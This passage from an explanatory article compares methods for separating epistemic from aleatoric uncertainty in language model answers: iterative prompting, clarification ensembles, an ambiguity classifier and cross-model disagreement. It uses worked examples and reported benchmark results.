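$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p^* p^*) = I_q(Y_1;Y_2) + \text{KL}(q_1 \,\|\, p^*) + \text{KL}(q_2 \,\|\, p^*)$$

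where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the model's overall distributions in each round. None of the parts can be negative, so the mutual information is a lower bound on the total error, and the program can estimate it without knowing $p^*$.

Suppose a model is split evenly between two years for a treaty, and it repeats whichever year appears in the prompt 90% of the time. The mutual information between the year in the prompt and the model's answer is 0.37 nats. If the model names Elsa and Anna equally often as princesses in *Frozen*, whichever name it has just read, the mutual information is 0.

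*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* reports that iterative prompting improved on ordinary agreement mainly for questions with several correct answers, where improvement is most needed, and helped little on standard single-answer questions.

Tomov and colleagues object that the method works only if models resist misleading text about things they know, and cite research showing that they often don't. A model that knows both princesses but 90% of the time repeats whichever name it has just read also scores 0.37. The score could also be misleading if the model always names the princess that the prompt leaves out, as a polite speaker might. The mutual information is then 0.69, although the model has shown that it knows both.

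The method can also miss ignorance. A model that keeps guessing between two years regardless of the prompt scores 0, and so does one that always names Sydney as Australia's capital. In both cases the error is in the last two terms of the formula, which the program cannot measure.

In the later tests by Tomov and colleagues, iterative prompting did little better than semantic entropy on MAQA. Those tests also penalised valid answers given in unexpected proportions, so they are poor evidence of how well the method finds wrong answers, but they give no reason to rely on it either.

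### Rewriting an ambiguous question

If the question itself is unclear, a program can spell out its possible meanings. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a language model write several clarifications $C$ of a question $x$. A second model, or the same one, answers each clarified version repeatedly. The entropy of all the answers together then splits as follows:

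$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y;C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_C\bigl[H(Y \mid x, C)\bigr]$$

This formula looks like the one for ensembles, with clarifications in place of models, but the two parts swap roles. Disagreement between readings of the question counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the uncertainty left within each reading counts as epistemic.

In the question "Who is the president of this country?", "this country" might mean the United States or France. If the two readings are equally likely and the model gives one name for each, the entropy is 0.69 nats, all from the ambiguity. If the model splits evenly between two names under each reading, the entropy is 1.39 nats, half from the ambiguity and half from uncertainty about who the president is.

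Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA and on a set of ambiguous instructions they built. The table shows AUROCs for telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones.

| Measure | AmbigQA | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Disagreement between generated clarifications | 0.72 | 0.81 |
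| Disagreement between the datasets' own clarifications | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The gap between the last two rows shows that the main difficulty is finding a question's possible readings. AmbigQA's ambiguities are often subtle, and some become apparent only after a reader checks Wikipedia.

The method assumes that unclear wording is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. A request to name one of Jupiter's four large moons breaks this assumption, because it is clear and still has four correct answers. With nothing to clarify, the disagreement between readings is 0, and the method attributes the entire entropy of 1.39 to ignorance. A rewriting model could instead invent distinctions, such as the largest moon or the one closest to Jupiter, and each would produce a different name. The system would then attribute the uncertainty to ambiguity and ask an unnecessary clarifying question.

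Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, skip the rewriting and ask a model several times to list every plausible answer. They then train a simple classifier on how often each answer recurs. If the same few answers appear on most runs, the model is probably sure of all of them, whereas many answers that each appear rarely suggest guessing. On a set of questions about stories, Llama 2 70B with this classifier identified ambiguous questions with 70.8% accuracy, compared with 47.0% when the researchers asked the model directly.

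A model that knows Jupiter's moons would list all four every time, so this approach can distinguish those answers from guessed treaty years. But the classifier has only two labels, ambiguous and clear, and would probably call the moon question ambiguous. Shi and colleagues make the confidence in a single answer proportional to its share of all listed answers times the probability that the question is clear. Each moon has a share of 0.25, and a high estimate of ambiguity would lower its confidence further.

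### Comparing different models

A model that repeats the same error looks certain, but another developer's model may not make that error. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses this to catch confident mistakes. It measures the average dissimilarity between a model's own answers, $U_{\text{within}}$, and between its answers and those of other models, $U_{\text{across}}$. The difference is the epistemic part:

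$$U_{\text{epistemic}} = U_{\text{across}} - U_{\text{within}}$$

The total score adds the two parts back together, so it is simply $U_{\text{across}}$. The following cases assume that dissimilarity is 0 for the same answer and 1 for different answers:

| Model being checked | Other models | Within | Across | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says Sydney | Always say Canberra | 0 | 1 | 1 |
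| Always says Ganymede | Always say Io | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Names four moons equally often | Do the same | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly among four years | Do the same | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Always says Sydney | Always say Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the model with other models marks Sydney as a doubtful answer, but it makes Ganymede look equally doubtful. It also doesn't distinguish the four moons from the four years.

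The experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks. To keep the number of samples equal, the researchers compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. On every task, the total score was better on average than within-model agreement at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and by 0.13 on translation from German. On SimpleQA, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

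The epistemic part was most useful where the models' own answers varied least. Among the 5% of responses with the lowest within-model uncertainty, the epistemic part was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. However, it often did worse than ordinary agreement when used alone, including on TriviaQA and AmbigQA.

It also worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. Across datasets, its AUROC correlated with this overlap at 0.72. On news summaries, which can be good in many ways, models often disagreed because they chose different content, not because one had made an error. The paper lists questions with several distinct correct answers as a limitation, which fits Tomov and colleagues' poor results with disagreement among three models.

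Shared training data weakens the method further. If all the models have learned the same misconception from the same websites, they agree and the score is 0, as in the last row of the table. The researchers chose models from different developers to avoid near-copies, but they still expected the training data to overlap. Adding more models would not help if they had learned from the same sources.

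### What the methods require

| Method | Information it adds | Preparation | Work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on pairs | Two independent answers to each training question | Training or fine-tuning | Score the answer twice |
| Higher-order calibration | Two or more independent answers per question | A large labelled sample for each group of predictions | One prediction |
| Iterative prompting | The model's reaction to an earlier answer | None | Several runs in sequence |
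| Clarification ensembles | Other readings of the question | A model that can write clarifications | Several samples per reading |
| Cross-model disagreement | Answers from other models | Access to comparable models | A few samples per model |

Hou and colleagues took under ten minutes on four high-end graphics processors to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model to write clarifications. Answering can take more computation, since ten samples for each of five readings would mean 50 answers. Cross-model comparison can use the same number of samples as ordinary agreement, but the operator has to run or pay for more than one model. On TriviaQA, adding just one model less than half the size of the one being checked improved the ranking.

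Training on pairs produces a method that takes little compute to use and has the strongest argument for handling the desert question correctly, but most question-answering datasets do not record independent answers from several people. Johnson and colleagues suggest using pairs only for fine-tuning, which would require far fewer than training from scratch. The pairs would have to include questions the model cannot answer, because otherwise it would never need to learn from the first answer to predict the second.

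The annotators who supply the pairs also have to know the subject. If two of them guess the year of the treaty, their answers will differ just as "camel" and "scorpion" do. A model trained on those pairs would learn to treat the wrong years as valid answers.
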